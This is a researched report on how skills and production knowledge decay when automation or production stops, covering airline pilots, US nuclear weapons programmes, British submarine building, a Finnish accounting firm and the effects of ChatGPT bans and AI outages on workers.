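Their own study is weaker evidence of decay, because it did not measure how well these pilots had navigated earlier in their careers. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay sharp, but none ever practised navigating with beacons alone. So they may have lost their navigation skills partly because they had stopped using them completely, not only because thinking skills are more fragile. But only two practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and the group still flew that way reasonably well.

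### Recent practice and hand control

Pilots' hand-flying skills fade somewhat. Casner and colleagues called the pilots in their study rusty and said this matched a 2010 study by Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues. In that study, airline pilots flew an approach by hand with one engine out, and those with more recent flying practice controlled the aircraft better.

*Flying the Needles*, a larger study of 126 airline pilots, also found that recent practice predicted precise control better than total experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, probably because they land less often. A pilot who flies 80 hours a month and makes half the landings would land 20 times a month on two-hour flights, but only four times on ten-hour flights.

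Pilots may not notice the decline. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres flown without automation. The pilots thought they had kept a high level of skill, but their average scores were below the standard for their licence on all five. On a five-point scale where 4 met the standard, they averaged 3.2 for take-offs and 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Casner counted only large deviations, which may be why Gillen's results look worse. Holding patterns also require a pilot to work out the aircraft's position, so the lowest score may partly reflect the thinking skills that Casner found weak.

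*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 pilots in Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 simulators to study which skills decline when pilots stop flying altogether. Eight met the US recent-experience rule, eight had not flown for 6 to 12 months, and eight had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work seemed to decline more than knowledge of basic flight control. Skill in gathering information, combining it and making estimates also seemed to decline more than skill in planning or communicating.

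These results partly support Casner's, though planning held up better. They also suggest that skill at operating the automation itself fades without practice. But half of all the pilots had difficulty programming or checking a holding pattern, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. The study can suggest which skills are vulnerable, but with only four pilots per group in each type of aircraft, it is too small to show how quickly they fade.

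### How fast unused skills fade

The standard source on how fast people lose skills they have learned but don't use is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reprints its figures and repeats the analysis for skills that involve physical movement, using only studies from 1998 or earlier.

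Both analyses express the loss as an effect size, which is the average score after the break minus the average before it, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). If the average falls from 80 to 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is −1. Someone who was average before the break would fall to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores.

| Time without use | All skills, 1998 (data points) | Movement skills, accuracy only (data points) |
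| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 (3) | Included in the row below |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Tatel's text gives slightly different figures for the two ends of the 1998 range, −0.01 and −1.40. The numbers do not fall steadily because each row pools different tasks and people. Movement skills barely declined in the first week, which fits Casner's finding, but declined a great deal after a year. The estimates for long breaks matter most for a fallback, but they rest on very few data points.

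Tatel then added newer studies, for a total of 457 sources, and fitted a straight line to the results. On that line, accuracy falls by roughly 0.25 standard deviations plus 0.08 for each month without regular use, or about 1.2 after a year. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of studies relevant to workplace training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with time. The 6.5-month estimate is therefore not a reliable half-life for professional skill in general.

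Some skills fade faster than others. Arthur and colleagues found a much larger loss on tasks scored for accuracy (−1.02) than on those scored for speed (−0.33), though the gap is small in Tatel's newer data. Accuracy also fell more slowly if people had occasional chances to perform the task. Skill faded faster on laboratory tasks than on real ones, but no faster on complex tasks than on simple ones. Casner and colleagues stress that retention depends on how well people first learned the skill. Psychologists have offered two main explanations for decay: memories weaken without use, or newer learning interferes with recalling older learning. The second seems plausible for a pilot who has spent years programming a flight computer.

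Relearning a skill is usually quicker than learning it the first time. Tatel describes early researchers who taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and then relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. This helps an institution that has time to retrain its lapsed experts, but a pilot whose automation fails in flight has no time to relearn.

### Air France 447

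On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published the official account, *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*, in 2012.

On Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots made excessive control movements and raised the nose sharply, which led to a stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but neither mentioned it. The aircraft fell from 35,000 feet to the sea in under four and a half minutes.

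Investigators found that the co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, as Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reported. The autopilot normally flies the aircraft at that height. People often cite the crash as proof that automation erodes flying skill, but it is closer to never-skilling, because the co-pilots had not learned this skill in the first place.

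The crash had other causes. Regulators knew that the probes could ice up but had not made airlines replace them. The cockpit did not directly display the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have revealed the stall. Cooperation between the pilots broke down. The accident proves that a crew can fail to fly a controllable aircraft after the automation disconnects, but nobody had measured these pilots' skills beforehand, so it cannot show how much of the failure was due to decayed flying skills.

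Casner's simulator test involved a similar failure in much easier conditions. Almost all the pilots tested also set off the stall warning, but 14 of the 16 responded to the first warning by lowering the nose. Unreliable airspeed apparently confuses experienced crews in general, so it would be wrong to blame the crash on two unusually weak pilots.

### Guidance, simulator checks and recent-experience rules

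In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. A rule issued that November requires simulator training in hand-flown departures and arrivals, stall recovery, and loss of reliable airspeed, which is how the Air France accident began. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) added guidance on manual flying, but its practices are only recommendations.

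The older and simpler US recent-experience rule requires an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and allows them to be done in a simulator. Tatel's line predicts an accuracy loss of about half a standard deviation after three months without use, so the limit seems reasonable for landing. But the rule does not require pilots to navigate without the computer or diagnose a faulty instrument, the skills Casner found weakest. In Lubold's study, pilots who met the rule had as much trouble with holding patterns as those who did not.

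In 2016 the auditors found that the FAA could not tell whether its safety alert had increased manual flying. Two of the nine airlines they visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. None of the simulator programmes they reviewed specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. One examiner told them that most pilots in a test "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. The FAA replied that it had always required training in manual flying and that the 2013 rule had strengthened this requirement.

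More recent evidence suggests that airlines still do little to encourage practice. Halldale's *APATS 2025 Keynote Urges Manual Flying Skills Training* describes a survey in which 76 per cent of airline respondents said their procedures did not encourage manual flying, and 23 per cent of pilots practised it whenever possible. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots also avoid it because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data.

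Simulator sessions may help less than they appear to. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised instrument failures in their airline's regular training did no better than those who did not. The researchers suggested that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for a new one. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators in 1983. The 2019 requirements made training more relevant by covering more situations, and pilots may fly better by hand as a result, but no study seems to have tested them before and after.

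### The risks of more practice

The main objection to more manual flying is that automation has made flying safer. The auditors who criticised the FAA also said that automation had contributed significantly to safety and controls an aircraft's path more precisely than a pilot can. If pilots switch it off to practise, passengers bear some of the risk. In Casner's study, pilots missed more speeds and altitudes when flying by hand, although the sample was too small to be sure the difference was real.

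The objection is especially strong at cruising height. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and airlines require the autopilot to keep that separation. The Air France crew needed to fly by hand at this height. Because of the autopilot requirement, pilots can safely learn that skill only in a simulator.

Near airports, airlines can limit the risk by allowing pilots to practice hand flying only in good weather and light traffic. But if airlines define those conditions too strictly, pilots get no practice. One airline the auditors visited allowed hand flying only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

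Thinking skills are easier to practise because the autopilot can stay on. A pilot can work out the aircraft's position or the next descent independently and compare the answer with the computer's. Airlines already expect crews to make some checks like this. But people's minds wander when they monitor a machine that is almost always right, so airlines would probably have to ask pilots for their answer before they see the computer's.

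Staff who use AI could practise in the same way, by recording their own judgement on some cases before looking at the system's. They may need this practice more than pilots do, because most office and professional work is more like navigation and diagnosis than steering. Pilots also have realistic simulators, regular tests and a licence that depends on passing them, which other staff usually lack. The pilots in Casner's study had learned to fly and navigate by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring findings about hand control might not hold for pilots who never mastered it.

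## Lost production knowledge in weapons plants and shipyards

Unlike a pilot's skill, which belongs to one person and can be tested in a simulator, a factory's ability to make something is spread across its workers, machines, suppliers and records. Nobody may know exactly which of these the product depends on. Two US nuclear weapons programmes and a British submarine programme had to rebuild this kind of ability after losing it because production or design work stopped for many years, not because of automation.

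### The warhead material Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on its submarine-launched Trident missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and closed the plant in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

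The NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan. The agency would open a new plant at its Y-12 site in Tennessee by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute that was easier to make.

All three parts of the plan went wrong. The new plant, the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late because the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. The NNSA used the pilot plant less than intended because it moved the money to other warheads. It dropped the substitute in 2000 because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet show that the substitute would behave the same way. The NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because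 it had done so before. In a review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million, about 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA then expected to spend on the whole refurbishment. Fixing production cost $22 million, and reviving the substitute cost $23 million. Keeping the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby cost $24 million, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

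### The missing impurity

Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the nuclear part of the W76, published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009. *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which monitors the laboratory, summed up the finding as "It's the impurity, stupid!"

The popular website Historic Mysteries gives more detail, though it is a weaker source than an official report. A substance in the original ingredients left an impurity that Fogbank needed to come out right, but the new plant's modern cleaning methods removed that substance. Once the scientists understood this, they could make Fogbank again and control its quality better than the original producers had.

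The original producers apparently never knew that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it or told anyone. This differs from tacit knowledge in the usual sense, because nobody had the knowledge, even as a skill they couldn't explain. The new plant might still have made bad batches with fuller records and help from retired staff.

If production had never stopped, the plant would probably have found the problem early. The first batches made with the new cleaning method would have failed, and the staff would have known what they had just changed. But when production resumed after a long gap, the building, equipment, workers and cleaning method were all new, which made the cause much harder to find.

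The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning had at least as much to do with the trouble as the lack of trained staff. The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis also wrote, in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009), that the NNSA had managed Fogbank badly. GAO's dates support these critics, since the plant opened a year late, which halved the time available for trial production, and the warhead was also a year late. But the NNSA needed two years of trial production only because it had forgotten a process it once ran routinely.

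### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), published before the NNSA ran into trouble with Fogbank, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear bomb depends on tacit knowledge as well as on equations and diagrams. If design work stops and the designers have no successors to teach, nuclear weapons will have been "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense, and a state that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

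MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence included the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In their summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against going to the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing a bomb would be too simple a job. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems whose difficulty the physicists had underestimated.

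When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it also stopped developing untested designs. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the NNSA, said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus". Younger staff practised instead with supercomputer simulations and underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that these helped the laboratories train a new generation. That generation's skill is hard to assess, because confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on the judgement of those same experts.

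A natural reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that rediscovery is easier than discovery. The Manhattan Project's scientists did not know whether a bomb would work, but any later team knows that it can, and so has a reason to persist when an experiment fails. Tools also improve, and work that once needed rare skill can become routine. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that at first worked only for exceptionally skilled people.

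Fogbank largely supports this reply. The NNSA knew that the material could be made, and it eventually made it with better control than before. But knowing this did not show which ingredient mattered, and it encouraged the NNSA to drop the substitute. The claim about uninvention therefore seems right in a weak form: a state can lose the ability for years, though probably not for good. Even a temporary loss is useful to people who want disarmament to last. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament harder to reverse.

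### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

A plutonium pit is the core of a thermonuclear weapon. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado produced pits from 1952 to 1989, including most of those in today's US stockpile, and the country has not produced them on a large scale since. The records are much better than those for Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) reports that the plant documented its work throughout, and that hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures are stored in a vault in Denver.

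Plutonium pit production has been slow to recover despite good records. The law required Los Alamos, the only site now able to produce pits, to make at least 10 in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. The NNSA would not tell The Washington Times (2025) whether it had met the target, because the answer was classified. In April 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*). Wright wanted 100 pits during the current administration and a rate of 80 a year by about 2030.

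The original 2018 plan was for Los Alamos to make 30 pits a year and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina to make 50. An NNSA memo of February 2026 doubled the Los Alamos target to 60 a year by the end of 2028 (Liang, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, 2026). GAO expected the Savannah River plant to cost over $22 billion and to be complete in September 2035, 46 years after Rocky Flats stopped making pits. In October the NNSA set a budget of $23.5 billion for the main building (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). The NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, had already told senators that the timeline and budget were "not acceptable" (Liang, *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*, 2026).

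Lost knowledge does not explain all of this. GAO attributes the delays at Los Alamos partly to trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material. The whole programme also lacked an integrated master schedule, which GAO had recommended in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

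The NNSA is building a new uranium plant at Y-12 while an older facility there still operates. The new plant's main building is about six years late, and its estimated cost has risen 58 per cent, from $4.73 billion to $7.45 billion. So the NNSA can build late and over budget even where it has not lost a production line. Part of the reason may be that it lost the skill of building plants. In the Fogbank case, GAO had already pointed to Y-12's lack of recent construction experience.

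### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain had a similar gap in submarine design. *Learning from Experience*, a 2011 study by the research institute RAND for the Ministry of Defence, reports that when the country ordered the Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, Vanguard. Employment at the Barrow shipyard, which had built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines, had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were skilled tradespeople, but many designers and engineers had left too.

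The yard had built surface ships during the gap, which kept some people employed, but they learned little about submarines. Many suppliers had stopped making submarine parts, so the plan to reuse equipment from older classes largely failed. The ministry had also cut its own expertise. It had stationed about 50 people at the yard to oversee the Vanguard boats, but only four for Astute. It gave responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine.

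Everyone expected computer-aided design to save labour. Older drawings contained little detail, so Barrow's tradespeople relied on experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. The new software eventually produced detailed instructions for each step, but these confused workers used to the old drawings and had to be adapted for them. The software also needed extensive modification, and few British designers knew how to use it. Construction began when few drawings were finished, so workers later had to tear out and redo some of their work.

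By August 2002 the Astute programme was more than three years late, and the ministry turned to General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. From 2003 about 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute. Roughly a dozen were at Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They helped set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer ways of assembling a submarine in sections. One of them later became the project's director at Barrow.

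The first boat, which joined the Royal Navy in August 2010, was still 57 months late, and the estimated cost of the contract rose by £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent. Testing had also caused problems because the yard had not tested the first boat of a new class for almost 17 years.

The overrun is a poor measure of what the lost knowledge cost, because the original price was unrealistic. VSEL, the yard's previous owner, had bid more, allowing for higher costs from suppliers that had not made submarine equipment for years. RAND judged that bid more realistic, but the ministry chose GEC Marconi's cheaper one. During negotiations, GEC Marconi's allowance for unexpected problems fell from £451 million to £133 million. Even the larger sum would have covered only a third of the overrun. Inflation and repeated changes of management also added to the cost.

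RAND thought the British government should have weighed the cost of continuous work against the cost of restarting after the gap, and budgeted for the restart. That seems right, since keeping thousands of people employed on submarines that nobody needed would also have been expensive.

### Gaps, records and the price of recovery

| | Fogbank | Plutonium pits | Astute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | From the 1980s to the mid-2000s | More than 35 years without large-scale production | Almost 20 years between designs |
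| What the records could not supply | The importance of an impurity | Working plants and trained staff | The judgement of experienced builders |
| Time to recover | 8 years from the start of the programme to the first warhead | 17 years from the 2018 plan to a finished second plant, if it opens on time | 13 years from contract to service |
| Money | $69 million in extra costs | Over $22 billion for the second plant | £1.35 billion over the original price |

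The sums are not comparable, because the figure for pits is the price of a new plant and the other two are overruns. Still, they show that the length of the gap does not predict the cost well. Fogbank and Astute had gaps of similar length, but Fogbank was one material, while building a submarine requires thousands of people and many suppliers.

A gap of about 20 years is dangerous because someone who was 45 when the work stopped is 65 when it resumes. A shorter gap leaves more people who can teach, but managers have to use them. At Barrow some experienced designers remained, but GEC Marconi put its design team in Farnborough, at the other end of England.

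The usual advice is to write more down. A U.S. Naval Institute article (2012) warned that submarine skills fade without deliberate effort, and recommended documenting, learning, remembering and using past lessons. Better records would surely have helped with Fogbank, but they would probably have left out the impurity. The old drawings at Barrow were complete enough only for people who already knew how to build a submarine. The boxes from Rocky Flats may save the NNSA many experiments, but they cannot replace a trained workforce. A small production run every few years would test the records, supplies and people together, although it would cost far more than an archive.

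Britain could also get help from Electric Boat, which had current experience because the United States had gone on designing submarines after the Cold War. Similarly, when the US Navy wanted to bring back celestial navigation, another academy was still teaching it. The NNSA, by contrast, had no other producer of Fogbank to consult.

### Wealthy states that could wait

Both governments were rich, considered the product essential to national defence and could keep paying when the work went wrong, so these cases are a biased sample. A company that lost a production method and could not afford to recover it would probably buy a substitute or leave the business, and few people would write a report about it. The cases show that lost production knowledge can be rebuilt, but not how often an ordinary organisation would manage it.

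The two states could also wait because their existing weapons still worked. The Navy kept its old W76 warheads in service for another year by replacing ageing parts. A study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, found that the plutonium in existing pits is ageing slowly and does not call the weapons' present performance into question. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) cite this study in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* to argue against hurrying production.

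A stock of finished material gives the same kind of protection. In November 2026 the NNSA approved Y-12 to resume making "binary" alloy, which goes into the cases around key warhead components. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026), the country had relied for two decades on a limited supply of older material. The country could therefore wait to resume production until two laboratories had checked the process and the product.

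An institution that loses AI would usually have less time to recover than a weapons plant or shipyard, because work such as diagnosing patients or deciding insurance claims cannot be done in advance. But restoring the ability to do most office work should cost far less, because it needs no plutonium plant or shipyard.

The Fogbank impurity is the example most likely to have a parallel in offices that adopt AI. An office's old method may have worked partly because of unwritten practices, such as a clerk calling customers about odd forms, or a weekly meeting where juniors heard seniors argue about difficult cases. If managers drop these practices after AI takes over the work and later bring back only the written procedure, staff could follow it exactly and still get worse results than before.

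## An accounting firm and AI users whose software was withdrawn

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm stopped using a program that had handled one part of its clients' accounts, and its accountants found that they could no longer do that work themselves. This is one of the few documented cases of an office that gave up automation and had to relearn a professional skill. Since 2023 many people have also lost access to an AI system at short notice, but most could switch to another or wait a few hours.

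### Seven years of automatic accounts

The main study of the firm is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), which uses the pseudonym AccComp. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, some of which own many buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over the years it is used, a practice called depreciation.

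In Finland the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation on its tax return. Suppose a machine cost €100,000, and the company writes off €20,000 a year in its accounts but only €15,000 on its tax return. After four years the accountant must be able to explain a difference of €20,000. If a client has hundreds of assets and somebody stops recording these differences, the error is hard to trace later.

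From 2008 a specialised program did nearly all of this. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. Its supplier updated it when the law changed. The program apparently followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the current sense, but it took over professional judgement.

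The firm dropped the program in 2015 because managers wanted one system for all accounting. The new system had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage them in Excel spreadsheets.

The researchers had come to the firm in November 2016 to study automation in general, and learned about the lost skill by accident when three experienced accountants said they were struggling. By September 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at the program's supplier. The evidence of lost skill comes from the recollections of only four employees, and nobody tested their skills before, during or after the years of automation. The dates are also a little uncertain, because the earlier *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) says the firm had used the program for over a decade, not seven years.

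### How the loss stayed hidden

The accountants trusted the program because it was very good. Before 2008, tax officials had often asked them about errors and unclear entries, but these questions almost stopped. When officials did ask, the program usually suggested an answer, and one accountant recalled simply pasting it into the reply.

The accountants gradually stopped following what the program was doing, keeping up with tax law, and checking the program's reports before sending them off. They rarely used the program's feature for explaining its calculations. The firm had assigned one accountant to attend the supplier's training and teach the others. One of the others often stopped listening during these sessions because the program would handle any change in the law anyway. The trained accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

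By then the remaining staff did not know enough to say what the new system needed. According to the 2018 paper, the firm decided to leave out what had been called a "luxury feature", the function that recorded differences between accounts and tax. One accountant said it took a year to notice that nobody was recording these differences. Clients and the tax agency had started asking why balance sheets did not match, and the firm had to pay the program's supplier to trace the missing amounts.

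Lost skill was only part of the problem. One of the accountants had never managed fixed assets without the program, an example of never-skilling. The managers had also bought a new system without checking everything the old one did, which could have caused errors even in a fully skilled office. Skilled accountants would probably have spotted the missing entries much sooner, but the researchers had no similar firm for comparison.

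### Four feedback loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a model of causes that feed back on each other. They started from a known pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy relieves a problem but weakens a slower, better one. For example, a tired person who drinks coffee feels better and has less reason to go to bed earlier. At the firm, the problem was laborious fixed-asset accounting.

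| Loop | How it worked |
| --- | --- |
| Mindfulness | Accountants do and check the work themselves, gain skill, and eventually find it easier |
| Reliance | The program does the work, which makes it easier immediately |
| Individual skill erosion | Accountants who rely on the program become complacent, pay less attention and lose skill, so the work would now be harder without it and they rely on it more |
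| Organisational skill erosion | The program improves the firm's results, so managers see no need to enforce training, and accountants pay even less attention |

A firm can benefit from both mindfulness and reliance, and the researchers do not recommend giving up automation. The danger is that reliance sets off the two erosion loops, which nobody notices while the program works. A manager who looks only at results will see them improve as the skill disappears. Bainbridge made a similar point about reliable plants in 1983 but concentrated on the operators. The accounting study also covers managers' reasons for letting training lapse.

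The model fits the interviews well, which is expected because the researchers built it from them. They also showed it to other professional accountants, who found it useful. This makes the model plausible, but it doesn't establish whether each link is causal or how strong it is.

The study does suggest a simple way to look for hidden loss. The head of the unit, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant replied that they came from the program's report. Managers could ask staff to explain a few AI outputs in the same way, without switching anything off.

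### Two years of relearning

The accountants could still open the old program to look at past clients' records. They copied its forms into Excel and tried to work out how it had calculated its figures, which solved some of the simpler cases. They also read its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions as they learned. The firm ran workshops on sample cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It bought advice from the program's supplier on the hardest cases.

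Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't say when the accountants fully recovered or what the total cost was. That total would include other work the accountants could no longer do. One who had mostly done basic accounting now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

The accountants asked for the automatic functions back, but managers at first refused because they thought staff should have the knowledge themselves. The firm later automated some repetitive steps in the new system. The accountants' team leader had found the switch to that system excruciating but came to see it as a useful return to basics. He still thought accounting firms' profit margins were too thin for them to do without automation.

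Two years is a long time to relearn one part of an accountant's job, especially in such favourable conditions. The head of the unit already knew the work, the supplier was still in business and willing to help, and the old calculations followed rules that people could reconstruct. A firm that lost an AI system might have none of these advantages. It could keep the system's past answers, but those might not be enough to work out how the system had reached its decisions.

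### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI, the chatbot's maker, responded to those concerns. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began and much less capable than current AI, so the ban's effects are now mainly of historical interest.

The first study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in output in Italy with the change in Austria and France. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered.

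That headline was too broad, because the fall was only in releases, meaning finished versions of software, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Other measures of their output did not change significantly.

Many Italians got round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought output had dipped because programmers were spending time getting round the ban.

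They replaced the paper a year later with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before and after the ban began. This time they found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced users' chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23 per cent, possibly because ChatGPT's code was then often wrong and beginners could not tell. Experienced users resolved fewer reported bugs and requests.

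A longer study of the same ban had a different result. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Beginners' output fell most, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that it rose.

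Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to measure the effect, because programmers plan, write and test code over weeks. This is plausible, and the beginners' improvement in the shorter study was already shrinking after two days. But the two studies took place in different countries and measured output differently, so their lengths may not fully explain why their results differ.

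The 6.4 per cent is an average that includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of the programmers had used it, the loss per user would have been about 26 per cent. Programmers who got round the ban could also have made the effect look smaller, although Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and thought it made little difference.

### Outages and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

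More recent research uses AI outages as natural experiments, since users do not choose when they happen. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, catalogued 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026, and compared their timing with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders there run programs to profit from price differences between exchanges, for example. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new program and what the existing programs do.

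On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of traders who released a new program fell by about a third. It was down by a similar amount two days later and rebounded on the third day, probably because traders were finishing delayed work. Programs already running traded as usual.

So an outage stopped people from making new tools with AI but not from using the tools they had already made. Similarly, an office that uses AI to write a spreadsheet is less exposed to an outage than one that sends every insurance claim to an AI system, at least until the spreadsheet needs repair. The blockchain does not show whether traders switched to another AI provider during the outage, so the fall of a third is the drop that remained after any switching.

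Wu also cites a more encouraging 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. They had apparently learned from the assistant, so relying on AI does not always make people worse at working without it.

In November 2026 a Microsoft outage interrupted the AI assistant Copilot along with Outlook email and the messaging service Teams (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix, and said AI had not caused it. Someone who lost Copilot that day could have opened another company's chatbot, but could not email a colleague for help through Outlook. Losing both at once is a common-mode failure. It also means the outage can't be used to measure dependence on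 AI, because any fall in output could be due to the missing email.

Governments can also cause a withdrawal. In June 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported that October. Customers could still use Anthropic's less advanced models or those of its competitors. The US Defense Department also moved in 2026 to phase out Claude. Unlike an outage, a phase-out gives staff time to prepare, and if the department replaces Claude with another company's model, they may never have to work without AI. Both events are relevant to rules about relying on one supplier.

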